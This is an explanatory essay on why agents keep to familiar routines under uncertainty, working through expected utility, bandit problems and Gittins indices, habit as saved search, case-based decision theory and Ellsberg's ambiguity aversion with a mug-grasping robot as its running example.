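# Why agents prefer familiar routines under uncertainty

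## The question and the terms it needs

In decision theory and robotics, an agent is anything that selects actions to reach a goal, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of control software. Agents that are unsure how their actions will turn out often keep to a routine, a procedure they have carried out before and can repeat in similar circumstances. Economists, psychologists and engineers have proposed several explanations, which take some care to distinguish because they predict the same behaviour in most everyday cases.

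Consider a robot arm that lifts mugs out of a bin. Its usual grasp, with the fingers closed around the rim, has worked in 18 of 20 attempts. It could also take a mug by the handle, which it has never tried. For the next mug the robot uses the rim grasp again. It might do so for any of these reasons:

- It expects the rim grasp to succeed more often, and lifting mugs is its goal (the instrumental explanation).
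- It prefers known odds to unknown odds, even when its average estimate of success is the same for both grasps (ambiguity aversion).
- Its own objective contains a term that rewards familiar states or actions as such (an intrinsic familiarity motive).
- It repeats the rim grasp because it used the rim grasp before, whatever came of it (repetition bias).

An opposite claim is that agents have an intrinsic novelty motive, a term in their objective that rewards new states or options for being new. A robot with this motive has a reason to choose the handle, so if it still chooses the rim, something else must outweigh that reason.

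### Belief and utility

Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, splits a decision into two ingredients. One is belief, or how probable each outcome is if the agent performs a given act. The other is utility, a number for how much the agent prefers that outcome to the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

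EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o given that the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The agent should choose the act with the highest total.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Without it, the walker gets either wet (0) or a dry, free walk (10). Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. Changing the utilities can reverse this choice, even if the forecast and the ranking of the outcomes stay the same. If being encumbered is worth 4, getting wet 2 and a dry, free walk 8, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker leaves it because getting wet matters less. A change of belief can have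 the same effect. With the original utilities and a 0.4 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella scores 6 against 5, so the walker leaves it because rain is less likely.

The mug robot's problem closely resembles one in *Accelerating Grasp Exploration by Leveraging Learned Priors*, where Li, Danielczuk and colleagues (2020) gave each candidate grasp an unknown probability of success and a payoff of 1 if the object came up and 0 if it did not. The robot's belief about a grasp consists of two counts, α for successes and β for failures, and its average estimate of success is α / (α + β). Starting both counts at 1 treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand. With those starting counts, the rim grasp has α = 19 and β = 3, so its estimate is 19/22, or about 0.86. The handle grasp has α = 1 and β = 1, so its estimate is 0.5. If a lifted mug has utility 1 and a dropped one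 0, these estimates are also the expected utilities, and the instrumental explanation needs nothing else to account for the choice.

The 0.5, though, comes from the starting counts, not from any experience with mugs. In Li and colleagues' own method, the starting counts are based on the output of a neural network, which uses a depth image of the object to predict how likely each grasp is to succeed. If the network rated the handle grasp at 0.95, the robot's beliefs would favour the handle before it had touched one. So being untried does not by itself make a grasp a worse choice.

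The averages also leave out how uncertain each estimate is. The option averaging 0.86 has a fairly narrow range of plausible success rates (a standard deviation of about 0.07), while the success rate of the one averaging 0.5 could be almost anything (0.29). This spread is estimation uncertainty, meaning how little the agent knows about an option's payoff or chance of success. For a single choice, expected utility theory uses only the average, so an agent that also minds the spread departs from the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on the theory's rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it.

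### Reward, policy and value

Researchers who build learning agents mostly use different terms, taken from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. Barto (2012) describes the set-up in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent senses the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links the states it observes to the actions it takes. The agent aims to collect as much future reward as it can, often with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on.

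For the mug robot, the reward is 1 for each mug lifted. The policy is the rule that makes it close on the rim when the camera shows a mug. Value covers the rewards from all the mugs still to come, so it can favor a different choice than the next reward does. With uniform starting counts, trying the handle lowers the robot's estimated chance of lifting this mug from about 0.86 to 0.5, but if the handle works 95 times in 100, the robot can use it to improve its chance of lifting every later mug. The value of information is the gain in later reward that an agent expects from what it will learn by making a choice.

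Expected total reward plays the part here that expected utility plays in decision theory, though the emphasis differs. As Barto points out, the mathematics of reinforcement learning takes the reward signal as given and leaves aside the processes that generate it. An engineer can include nearly anything in the reward, such as a bonus for doing what the agent has often done, and the same learning procedure will maximise it. But repetition bias need not appear in the reward. A policy that becomes more likely to produce whatever action it produced last will repeat the rim grasp, even if nothing in the robot's objective favours the rim.

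### Three things called familiarity

People call something familiar when they have often seen it, have often done it, or know well what to expect from it. The first two are familiarity in the strict sense, which is how often the agent has met a state or carried out an action, and the difference between them matters. The third is low estimation uncertainty about a payoff. These senses are hard to tell apart in the basic example because the rim grasp is both well practised and well understood, but small changes to the example separate them.

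A familiar state is different from a familiar action. The robot may have seen mugs lying handle-up thousands of times without ever having used the handle grasp. If the bin held wine glasses instead, the rim grasp would still be well practised, but the state would be new, and the grasp's record with mugs might be a poor guide to how well it would work. When the robot chooses between the two grasps, both start from the same state, a mug in the bin, so the familiarity of that state cannot favour either one. Only the states that follow can differ, such as a mug hanging by its rim or by its handle.

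Practice does not guarantee knowledge of the payoff either. Li and colleagues assume that the robot can detect whether a grasp has succeeded, and they mention force sensors called load cells as a way to do it. With the load cells disconnected, the robot could perform the rim grasp 20 or 2,000 times and its counts would still be 1 and 1.

The reverse happens too: an agent can be confident about an option that it has never used. Li and colleagues could choose how heavily the network's predictions weighed in the robot's beliefs, and the heaviest setting they tried made a prediction count for as much as 100 real attempts. At that setting, a rating of 0.95 for the handle grasp leaves a standard deviation of about 0.02, much tighter than what 20 actual attempts have taught the robot about the rim. (Confidence of this kind can be misplaced. In their simulations on 3,000 object poses, the best results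 came from the lightest of the four weights, five attempts.)

A well-known payoff may be a bad one. A grasp that has failed in 18 of 20 attempts leaves exactly as much estimation uncertainty as one that has worked in 18 of 20.

Novelty is the lack of earlier encounters with a state or option, whatever the agent knows about its payoff, so the handle grasp is still novel even if the network rates it confidently. Surprise applies to observations and is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to what the agent then observed. Under the beliefs from uniform starting counts, success and failure with the handle grasp each have a probability of one half and a surprise of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Success with the rim grasp, the robot's routine, has a surprise of 0.15, and failure has a surprise of 1.99, the highest of the four results.

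### Intrinsic and extrinsic, internal and external

A familiarity motive can be internal to the agent without being intrinsic, though the two ideas are easy to confuse. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, criticized psychologists' accounts of the concept as not operational and sometimes inconsistent. Their later paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, distinguishes internal from external motivation by whether the reward arises within the organism or outside it, for instance from other people. It distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic motivation by the kind of reward.

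Their example is a child who does his homework thoroughly. If he does it to avoid punishment by his parents, his motivation is external and extrinsic. If he does it because he believes it will help him get the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal, since nobody is pressing him, but still extrinsic, since the homework is a means to something else. If he enjoys the mathematics as much as a video game, his motivation is internal and intrinsic. One activity can also involve both extrinsic and intrinsic motivation. A child who loves tennis and dislikes cycling will cycle to the court, where the ride is extrinsically motivated because it gets him to a game he plays for its own sake.

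Oudeyer and Kaplan think that the test of "for its own sake" can become circular, and they prefer a criterion from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A motivation is intrinsic if the interest of a situation depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent perceives now and what it remembers, regardless of what the information means. Looking for surprising situations of any sort qualifies, but looking for food does not, because the agent has to treat certain signals as signals of food. A motivation to seek highly predictable situations also qualifies, and Oudeyer and Kaplan accept this, although such a motivation would not typically drive exploration. This matters here because much of the literature uses "intrinsic motivation" as if it meant curiosity.

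*Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior* (Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2025) restates the two distinctions for machines. The first is whether the agent or its environment computes the reward, and the second is where the standard for that reward comes from. A robot that monitors its own battery and tries to hold it at 50% computes its reward internally, but its motivation is extrinsic because the 50% target came from outside. If the standard is instead a model of the agent's own past experience, the motivation is intrinsic. Two robots with identical software can then develop different preferences because they have had different experiences.

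In the mug example, the robot might use the rim grasp because an operator scores each lift, which is an external and extrinsic motive. Or it might use the rim grasp because that grasp drains less power and the robot has a fixed battery target, which is an internal and extrinsic motive. Both explanations are instrumental. The robot has an intrinsic familiarity motive only if its record of its own past generates a reward for staying close to that past.

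Barto doubts that extrinsic and intrinsic reward can be separated this cleanly, and sees a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic. He treats the learning agent as one component of an animal or robot, so every reward signal comes from somewhere inside the organism, including those set off by a pat on the head. Part of his case rests on simulations in which researchers searched for the reward functions that gave agents the highest evolutionary fitness, measured separately, across many environments. Rewarding behaviour that is useful nearly everywhere could raise fitness, even when that behaviour was not itself part of the fitness measure.

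Similarly, evolution or a designer might build in a reward for familiar actions because sticking to them usually works. The reward would then be instrumental for the designer and intrinsic for the agent. Barto's continuum is a good reason to be careful about a reward's origins, but the question about the mug robot can still have a definite answer as long as it concerns the agent's own objective and not why the agent was built that way.

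### Beliefs or values

Expected utility theory gives no support for calling the instrumental robot rational and the familiarity-loving one irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. A robot can maximise expected utility while preferring its old grasp, just as a person can while preferring to give money away.

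Suppose the network rates the handle grasp at 0.95 and the robot fully accepts the rating, but the robot's objective adds 0.10 whenever it performs a well-practised action. The outcome "mug lifted by the rim" is now worth more to it than "mug lifted by the handle". The practised rim grasp scores 0.86 + 0.10 = 0.96 and the handle scores 0.95, so the robot correctly chooses the rim. A second robot has no such bonus but also chooses the rim, because it distrusts the network and puts the handle at 0.80. Both maximise expected utility, but only the first knowingly gives up successful lifts, about nine in every hundred.

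So knowing that either robot maximises expected utility tells us very little about it, and we can't tell which of the two it is from a single choice. The dispute is about where familiarity enters the calculation. On the instrumental explanation, it enters through the agent's beliefs, because past attempts are evidence about what will work. On the intrinsic explanation, the agent values familiarity itself, and would still do so if the evidence were complete. The same agent can also value novelty. Kim and colleagues' objective has one term for observations that resemble the agent's past and another for gaining information.

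The remaining two explanations fit this division less well. An ambiguity-averse robot differs in how it turns an uncertain belief into a choice. It need not believe that the handle will fail, and its objective need not favor rims. A robot with a pure repetition bias may reach for the rim because it did so last time, even if its beliefs are accurate and its objective counts only lifted mugs.

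## Choosing the familiar because it is more likely to work

An agent that wants good results and remembers its past ones will often repeat what it did before, even if it doesn't value familiarity itself. This is the core of the instrumental explanation, and it requires very few assumptions. But the same assumptions sometimes favour trying something new, so most of the theory concerns when an agent should keep its routine and when it should change it.

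### How a track record becomes an estimate

The mug robot's estimate of 0.86 for the rim grasp comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. A grasp with success rate θ produces a given sequence of 18 successes and 2 failures with probability θ¹⁸(1 − θ)². Because the robot's starting counts of one success and one failure make every rate equally plausible at first, it now weights each rate by that amount. The weighted average of θ is

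(18 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 19/22 ≈ 0.86

*Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) sets out the standard version of this calculation, in which a result from one option doesn't change the beliefs about the others. So 20 attempts with the rim grasp have taught the robot nothing about grasping the handle.

The estimate for the rim is a little below the raw success rate of 0.90 because the starting belief pulls it towards one half. If the robot reaches 180 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate rises to 181/202, or about 0.90. More experience at the same success rate raises the estimate slightly, but only if that rate is higher than the starting estimate of one half. A grasp that worked in 2 of 20 attempts has an estimate of 3/22 (0.14), and the robot should prefer almost any untried grasp to it.

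Most routines don't have poor records, because agents tend to drop procedures that fail. This selection gives familiar routines an advantage that doesn't depend on any single record. Suppose that success rates among possible grasps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a robot has tested three grasps thoroughly and kept the best. The grasp it kept has an average success rate of 0.75, while an untested fourth grasp has an average of 0.5 and only a one in four chance of being better.

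### When there is only one choice to make

If the robot has just one mug to lift, only the average estimate matters, because the probability that a grasp succeeds is the average of its possible success rates, weighted by how plausible the robot finds each. Suppose one grasp works exactly half the time, a second is untried and the robot has a uniform belief about its success rate, and a third either always works or never does, with equal odds. Each has a 0.5 probability of lifting this mug, so the instrumental explanation gives no reason to prefer any of them. Ordinary risk aversion gives no reason either, because economists model it through how utility grows with the size of a payoff, and here there are only two payoffs, a lifted mug and a dropped one.

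Saying that an agent picks its routine because it is "more confident of success" can mean two things. The agent may estimate a higher chance of success for the routine, which is a good instrumental reason to choose it. Or it may have the same estimate for both options but more evidence for the routine's, which gives it no instrumental reason, so its preference must have another source, such as a dislike of unknown odds. For example, a grasp that has succeeded in 400 of 1,000 attempts has a well-supported estimate of 0.40, but for picking up a single mug it is a worse choice than a grasp whose estimate of 0.5 is a pure guess.

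### When the choice repeats

Now suppose the robot has two mugs to pick up. It has a known grasp that works exactly half the time and an untried grasp whose success rate it believes is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so both grasps have the same expected success rate. Using the known grasp twice gives 1.0 expected successes.

If the robot tries the new grasp first, it succeeds with probability 1/2. Its estimate for the new grasp then rises to 2/3, and it uses the new grasp again. If the first attempt fails, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the robot goes back to the known grasp at 1/2. The expected total is

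½ × (1 + 2/3) + ½ × (0 + 1/2) = 13/12 ≈ 1.083

The extra 1/12 of a success is the value of information. The robot gains it because it can repeat the new grasp if it works and return to the familiar one if it fails. If the robot tries the new grasp second, there is no third mug on which to use the result, so the total falls back to 1.0.

Here the wide spread of plausible success rates favours the untried option, because an agent learns most from the options it knows least about. The spread made no difference when there was only one choice to make. If the robot had started with 50 imaginary successes and 50 imaginary failures for the new grasp instead of one of each, a success would move its estimate only from 0.5 to about 0.505, and the expected gain from trying the new grasp first would shrink from 0.083 to 0.0025.

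With two mugs to pick up, the robot does better to stay with the known grasp if that grasp's estimated chance of success is above 5/9, or about 0.56. The rim grasp, at 0.86, is far above this. Trying the handle first would give the robot no useful information, because even a success would raise the handle's estimate only to 2/3, and the robot would go back to the rim either way. The handle would need six successes in a row to overtake the rim (7/8 against 19/22).

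This changes if the bin is large enough. One crude rule is to use the handle until it first fails, then return to the rim for good. If the rim's rate is exactly 19/22, this rule does better than always using the rim when at least about 850 mugs remain, and rules that allow more failures before switching back need fewer mugs to do so. The robot's beliefs about the two grasps are the same whether the bin is small or large, so an observer who doesn't know how many mugs are left can't tell which grasp it ought to choose.

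### The Gittins index

Researchers call this kind of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs a multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In principle an agent can solve it exactly by working backwards from every possible sequence of results, but *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that this is intractable in most cases. The statistician John Gittins found an exception in 1979. If the choices go on forever and each reward counts a constant fraction γ as much as the one before, the agent can give each option a number based only on that option's record, and does best by always choosing the option with the highest number.

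The number, now called the Gittins index, generalises the break-even point of 5/9 in the two-mug problem. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (2026) gives the usual definition. Imagine that the agent has to pay a fixed charge for each use of the option and may quit whenever it likes. The index is the charge at which it is indifferent between quitting at once and carrying on. Equivalently, it is the highest average reward that the agent can get from the option by choosing well when to stop:

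index = max over stopping rules τ of E[Σ γᵗ × rewardₜ] / E[Σ γᵗ]

with both sums running over the uses before the agent stops. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, put the idea more simply: compare each uncertain option with a certain one that is equally good.

When options have the same average estimate, the index is higher for those the agent knows less about. The three states below show this for γ = 0.75, each with an average estimate of 0.5. *Gittens Index* (2019) reprints the values from a table in Gittins's 1979 paper. The counts include the starting success and failure, as in Stanford University's *Lecture 5*, so the first row is an option the agent has never tried.

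| Successes, failures | Average estimate | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.6211 |
| 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5760 |
| 3, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5554 |

The untried option is worth as much as one with a known success rate of 0.62. Its extra value comes from what the agent could learn by trying it, and shrinks as evidence accumulates. This differs from a novelty bonus because the agent gains nothing from newness itself, and the extra value would disappear if there were no later choices to improve.

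With γ = 0.75, though, the premium is too small to make the handle the better choice for the mug robot. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) points out that an option's index is never lower than its average. The rim grasp's index is therefore at least 0.86, compared with 0.62 for the handle. The Stanford lecture's example compares a poorly known slot machine with counts of 1 and 2 to a well-known one with counts of 10 and 10. At this discount, the first has an index of 0.4256 and the second at least 0.5, so the better-known option is again the right choice.

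More patient agents place more value on trying uncertain options. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, when rewards follow a bell curve, the Gittins index a very patient agent assigns to an option approaches the highest average reward still plausible for it. Such an agent may try an option with a low estimated average if it could turn out to be excellent.

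The theorem applies less widely than the idea behind it. According to *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015), every known proof depends on the endless horizon and the constant discount. With a fixed number of trials, always choosing the option with the highest index can do worse than the best policy, although the two strategies were almost indistinguishable in the paper's tests with two options and short horizons.

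### What brings the routine back

The two-mug calculation assumes that a failure uses up only one attempt and that the old grasp is still available afterwards. If either assumption is false, the routine can easily become the better choice again.

The second assumption fails when a loss is irreversible. Suppose that every failure with the new grasp breaks the gripper. Trying the new grasp first then gives 0.83 expected successes instead of 1.083, so the known grasp, at 1.0, is better. The two choices are equally good if one failure in three breaks the gripper. An agent that avoids untested options when a mistake could end the series may be calculating well, whatever its attitude to novelty.

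A penalty for switching has a similar effect. If each change to the gripper's settings loses the robot the equivalent of 0.056 successes, that cancels the gain from experimenting, because the robot loses this amount when it switches and has an even chance of losing it again by switching back.

A puzzle known as Pandora's box, which Scully and Terenin use to introduce the index, shows how much depends on such costs. An agent can open any number of boxes, paying for each, but keeps only one prize. One box is already open and contains a prize of 10. A second box costs 1 to open and contains either 14 or nothing, with equal odds. A third also costs 1 and contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Taken alone, the closed boxes are worth 6 and 2.6 after costs, which makes the sure 10 look better than either. But the 10 is still there after a disappointment, so opening the second box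 and then taking the better prize is worth

½ × 14 + ½ × 10 − 1 = 11

The index of a closed box is the sure prize at which opening the box stops being worthwhile. The index is 12 for the second box and 13 for the third, so an agent that already has a prize of 10 should look further. If opening a box costs 3 instead of 1, the indices fall to 8 and 3, and the agent should keep the 10, even though its tastes and the odds haven't changed.

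The same puzzle can be used to measure the value of planning. An agent that looks one step ahead opens the second box first, because that box offers the larger immediate improvement. The best plan is to open the third box first, and the second only if the third is empty. This plan is worth 11.4 and the other order is worth 11.3, so the extra planning gains 0.1. If the effort of finding the best plan outweighs that gain, the agent does better with the simpler rule. A familiar procedure needs hardly any planning, so it can be the better choice overall even when an agent that could plan without effort would find something superior.

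### Custom as saved search

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker used costs like these to explain habit in general. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they argued that economists could usefully treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. Custom was an obvious difficulty for this approach. John Stuart Mill had written that inherited maxims and habits of thought could guide rulers even against their private interests. Stigler and Becker replied that people form such habits by investing time in learning about their environment and developing the skills to cope with it. Because gathering and analysing information takes time and effort, habit is often the more efficient response to a moderate or temporary change.

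Their example is a shopper who buys one unit of a good in every period. A search costs C and finds a seller at price p. If the shopper keeps returning to that seller without searching again, the price rises by a fraction δ with each purchase. The cheapest number of purchases to make between searches is approximately

r = √(2C / (δp))

If a search costs $5, the good costs $10 and the price rises by 1% per purchase, the shopper should search once every ten purchases. Each unit then costs about $10.95 on average, including the search, compared with $15 for a shopper who searches every time. An observer would see nine repeat visits in a row to a seller who is no longer the cheapest, and might well attribute them to loyalty. If the price rises by 4% per purchase, the shopper should search once every five purchases.

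Practice can also make the routine itself more productive. Stigler and Becker consider why people who hear a lot of good music come to want more of it. In their account, the listener's taste is constant, but each hour of listening produces more enjoyment because the listener has become better at appreciating music. A robot whose controller improves with use is in the same position: its past attempts have raised the true success rate of the grasp as well as the estimate. (This also gives a reason to practise a promising new grasp that starts badly, provided that enough mugs remain.)

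The number of remaining trials matters for people too. Stigler and Becker observe that a permanent change in the environment usually alters young people's behaviour more than old people's. They argue that this can happen even if the two groups have identical preferences, because older people have fewer years to earn back the cost of new skills and more skills suited to the old environment. They concede that custom also predicts stable behaviour in a stable environment, so the two explanations differ only in what they predict when prices and incomes change.

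### Leaving actions out

The agents discussed so far don't know how well an option works. The economist Ronald Heiner was more interested in agents who are bad at recognising when an action suits the situation. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), he argued that such agents can do better with fewer actions to choose from.

Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, gives a compact version of his argument. Let p be the probability that the circumstances suit a certain action. If they do, the agent uses the action with probability r and gains g. If they don't, the agent still uses it with probability w, by mistake, and loses ℓ. Having the action available therefore changes the agent's expected payoff on each occasion by

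p × r × g − (1 − p) × w × ℓ

This is positive only if

r / w > (ℓ / g) × (1 − p) / p

The left side measures the agent's reliability, and the right side is the threshold it must exceed for the action to do more good than harm. Suppose the handle grasp is better than the rim grasp for one mug in five, so p = 0.2, and using it gains 10 on those mugs and loses 5 on the others. The threshold is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the robot must be more than twice as likely to use the handle on a suitable mug as on an unsuitable one.

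If a robot uses the handle on 90% of the suitable mugs and 30% of the unsuitable ones, the ratio of the two rates is 3. In 100 mugs, it gains 180 from 18 correct uses and loses 120 from 24 mistaken ones, so it should keep the handle grasp even though most of its uses are mistakes. If it uses the handle on 50% of the unsuitable mugs, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the losses rise to 200. It would then do better without the handle grasp, even if it knew exactly how well the grasp worked on each kind of mug.

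The threshold rises steeply as the right conditions for an action become rarer. If the handle suits only one mug in fifty, the ratio has to exceed 24.5, so Heiner expects agents to leave out actions that would help only under rare conditions. Familiarity isn't part of the condition, but practice is one way to learn when an action is appropriate, so a well-practised action will often meet the condition when an equally good new one doesn't. Agents needn't calculate any of this. Langlois points to a selection argument, in which agents with too many unreliable actions do worse and then either disappear or copy their more successful rivals.

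Heiner went further and claimed that greater uncertainty leads to more predictable behaviour. In *Uncertainty, Flexibility, and the Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1991), Langlois and Thomas Miceli found that this holds only in some conditions. Their agent faces two possible states of the world. Each state has a specialised action that pays only in that state, while a general-purpose action pays a smaller amount in both. Suppose the specialised actions pay 10, the general-purpose action pays 6, and the agent recognises the state correctly 80% of the time. If one state occurs 90% of the time, always using the action suited to it yields an average of 9, while acting on what the agent perceives yields 8, so a fixed routine is best. If the states are equally common, the routine yields only 5 and acting on perception still yields 8. In this example, more uncertainty about the environment makes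 the best behaviour less predictable.

Heiner's effect appears only when volatility also makes the state harder to recognise. If accuracy falls to 55%, responding yields 5.5 and the agent should switch to the general-purpose action, which yields 6. It is then following a routine again, but a different one. A robot in this position might stop choosing between its practised grasps and start scooping everything up with a tray, even if it had rarely used one. In such cases uncertainty favours simple procedures that work everywhere, which are not always familiar.

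### Settling for what has worked

The calculations above all need probabilities, even for options that the agent has never tried. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a decision rule that does without them. The agent remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem, an act and a result, and judges an act by its results in problems similar to the present one. With an aspiration level H, which is roughly the result that the agent regards as good enough, the score of an act is

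U(a) = Σ s × (u − H)

where the sum runs over the remembered cases in which the agent chose that act, u is the utility of the result, and s is the similarity of the old problem to the new one, from 0 to 1. An act that the agent has never tried has no cases to add up, so its score is zero.

Suppose the robot treats all mugs as alike and values a success at 1 and a failure at 0. With an aspiration level of 0.5, the rim grasp scores 18 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 8. The score is above zero, so the robot uses the rim again, whether 850 or 850,000 mugs are left. With an aspiration level of 0.95, the score is −1, and the robot tries the handle. The aspiration level affects whether the robot tries something new, as the horizon and the starting belief do in the bandit problem. If it is too low, the agent can settle on the first satisfactory act it finds and never learn about a better one. *Case-Based Consumer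 Theory* applies the idea to shoppers, who may keep buying one product without maximising their utility.

The formula also favours well-practised acts in a less obvious way, because it adds up results instead of averaging them. At an aspiration level of 0.5, a grasp with 60 successes in 100 attempts scores 10, while a grasp with 9 successes in 10 attempts scores 4. The robot chooses the grasp with the lower success rate because it has tried that grasp more often. Gilboa and Schmeidler also describe a version that averages the results, which reverses the ranking (0.1 against 0.4).

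On the most natural reading, this is still an instrumental explanation, because the agent uses its past as evidence about what works. But Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, also allow a second reading, in which the memory of choosing an act changes how desirable it is. Positive values of u then describe an agent that forms habits, and negative values describe one that gets bored and seeks change. The same formula and the same choices can therefore fit either an instrumental or an intrinsic explanation.

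The 1996 paper also shows how a case-based agent can avoid getting stuck. The agent has to be "realistic", adjusting its aspiration level towards the best average result it has had so far, and "ambitious", raising the level above that average from time to time, though less and less often. An agent that does both and faces the same problem repeatedly will, in the long run, choose the best act almost all the time. If it is realistic but not ambitious, it may pick an act at random and stay with it forever. If it starts with a high aspiration level and never adjusts it, it uses all its options about equally often. Starting high and then adjusting can also work, but how high is high enough depends on the payoffs, which the agent doesn't know. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that continuing to raise the level now and then matters more than starting with a high one.

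Gilboa and Schmeidler have also criticised their own default value. In *Act Similarity in CBDT*, a house buyer who follows the basic theory is as likely to buy in a neighbourhood she doesn't know as in one she does, because both houses are new acts with a score of zero. They fix this by letting evidence about one act count towards similar acts. A robot that has lifted jugs by the handle then has some reason to expect the handle of a mug to work, and it may prefer a grasp similar to one it has used over an entirely new one.

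### Whether the explanation could be wrong

Critics of the instrumental explanation can point out that it seems to fit any choice. If the robot ignores a handle grasp that a reliable network rates at 0.95, perhaps it distrusts the network, switching takes too much effort, or it expects few more mugs. If it tries the handle, perhaps it values the information. With enough freedom to make assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the effort involved, a theorist can explain after the fact why it kept the routine or why it abandoned it. Stigler and Becker accept part of this criticism, writing that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and they ask readers to judge it by how much behaviour it explains compared with its rivals.

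This is a serious objection to explanations that infer an agent's beliefs from the choice they are supposed to explain. It has less force when an experimenter can change the beliefs, because the instrumental explanation then predicts a particular change in behaviour. If the robot starts with a uniform belief about the handle and watches an identical robot lift 19 of 20 mugs by it, its estimate for the handle rises to 20/22, or 0.91, above the rim's 0.86. The robot should then switch to the handle, even though it has never used the handle itself. The experimenter can also vary the number of trials remaining. With equal averages and no switching cost, the agent should prefer the untried option when two trials remain and have no preference when one remains.

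An agent may not change its mind after seeing evidence, however. A robot that started with 50 imaginary successes and 50 imaginary failures for the handle would estimate the handle's chance of success at only 69/120, or 0.58, after the same demonstration, and by its own estimates it would be right to keep using the rim. The experimenter would have to ask for the robot's estimates or read the counts from its memory before ruling out the instrumental explanation.

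## Choosing the familiar because its odds are known

When one mug is left, the instrumental explanation treats a grasp that works exactly half the time and an untried grasp with an estimated one-half chance of working as equally good. Many people facing a choice like this prefer the option whose odds they know, and some will pay for it. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, can keep an agent with its routine even if the agent doesn't expect better results from it and has no liking for familiar things.

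Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people deliberately prefer options whose odds they know to ambiguous ones. He used "ambiguity" to describe information so scanty, unreliable or conflicting that the agent has little confidence in its estimate of the odds.

### Two urns and three colours

Ellsberg's first example has two urns, each with 100 balls that are red or black. One has 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown proportion. A player wins $100 if the ball drawn is the colour they bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and the same goes for black. No set of probabilities fits these choices, because if red is more likely in the known urn than in the unknown one, black must be less likely. Many of the people Ellsberg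 asked kept their preference even when the known urn had only 49 winning balls in 100.

His second example shows which axiom the usual choices break. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The player first chooses between betting on red and betting on black, then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". The chances of winning each bet are as follows.

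| Bet wins on | Lowest possible chance | Best estimate | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People very often choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, the two bets with known odds. This violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom of the statistician L. J. Savage's version of expected utility theory, which holds that if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that shared payoff shouldn't affect the choice between them. The bets on red and black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both paid $100 on yellow instead, they would become the second pair, so a player who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The usual choices require contradictory probabilities, since the first implies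 P(red) > P(black) and the second implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Ellsberg collected these responses informally, by asking people what they would do. Chew, Ebstein and Zhong (2012), in *Ambiguity aversion and familiarity bias*, offered 325 people in Beijing real payments for a similar bet with decks of cards. Although the unknown deck paid 20% more, 49.4% of them bet on the deck with a known 50–50 split. An expected utility maximiser would choose the known deck only if it thought its chance of winning with the unknown deck was below about 0.42.

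### Ranking options by their worst plausible expectation

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a decision rule that produces these choices. The agent doesn't settle on one probability distribution. It has a set C of distributions that it regards as possible, calculates the expected utility of an act f under each, and scores the act by the lowest result:

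V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

The agent then chooses the act with the highest score, which is why economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. If C contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as maximizing ordinary expected utility.

In a 1989 journal article, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent follows this rule exactly when its preferences satisfy five axioms. Three are standard: ordering, continuity and preferring options that do better in every state. The other two replace the usual independence axiom, under which mixing two options with any third option leaves their ranking unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state. They also require that an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, a bet on red from Ellsberg's unknown urn could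 have no chance of winning, and so could a bet on black, but a half-and-half mixture of the two has a one-half chance whatever the urn contains.

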